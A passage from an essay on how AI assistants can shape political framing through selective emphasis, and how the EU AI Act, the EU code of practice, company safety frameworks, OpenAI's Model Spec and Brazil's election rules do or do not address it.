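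The political views that people group together change over time. Margaret Thatcher, a conservative, voiced strong concern about climate change in the 1980s. A model trained on later American text might present the same concern as left-wing, and a reader who has only seen it presented that way may find a conservative case for it strange. If so, whoever won the earlier arguments gains power, and a thinker who wants to combine ideas differently has a harder job. This is a theory, and nobody has yet measured how strong the effect is.

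### What the rules cover

An AI developer could instruct its assistant to explain housing shortages mainly by pointing to landlords who leave flats empty. Even if every fact were accurate, each answer ended with a sentence on planning law, and the developer published the instruction, this could change how millions of people see the issue.

The EU's AI Act almost certainly allows a general assistant to shape how people see an issue such as housing. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines say that lawful persuasion falls outside the ban.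 The Act also classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but an assistant that answers questions about housing isn't intended for that. The duties for high-risk systems also don't apply yet.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Companies that sign it agree to assess and reduce four kinds of risk from their most capable models, including "harmful manipulation". The code describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through means that include persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. A regulator could argue that selective emphasis on that scale is a distortion. But the code doesn't explain how to tell distortion from an ordinary point of view, and the company makes the first assessment of its own model. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did.

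Google DeepMind and OpenAI have moved in opposite directions on testing for persuasion. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for. The new threshold covers models that somebody could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Its earlier ratings relied mainly on how persuasive people thought a message was, which Chen and colleagues point out is a poor guide to whether it changes minds. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies, which prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. Both companies' approaches mainly address what customers might do with a model, so neither would stop the housing assistant.

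The most relevant rule here is in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published guide to how its models should behave. It forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts selective emphasis as a form of steering. But OpenAI can change the rule whenever it likes.

In March 2026 Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from recommending or ranking candidates and parties, or giving opinions on them, including honest and openly stated ones, even when a user asks. Tests some weeks later suggested that compliance was incomplete, according to an AFP report in Black Belt News Network. The ban prohibits a chatbot from saying that one candidate is better on crime, but still allows it to present crime as the main issue of the election, which could help the same candidate.

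A law against slanted emphasis would require someone to decide what the right emphasis is, which would give the government the power it was trying to take from companies. The dispute over "woke" AI shows how quickly neutrality becomes a partisan question. Procedural rules avoid some of this problem. A regulator could require companies to publish their system prompts, as xAI now does, and to report changes in how their models answer a fixed set of political questions. Dias wants checks on whether a model applies the same standards of evidence to users with different politics, and Hewitt and colleagues propose using their benchmark to monitor models over time. Such checks could detect an owner suddenly changing a model's answers, but not a framing that all models have shared from the start.
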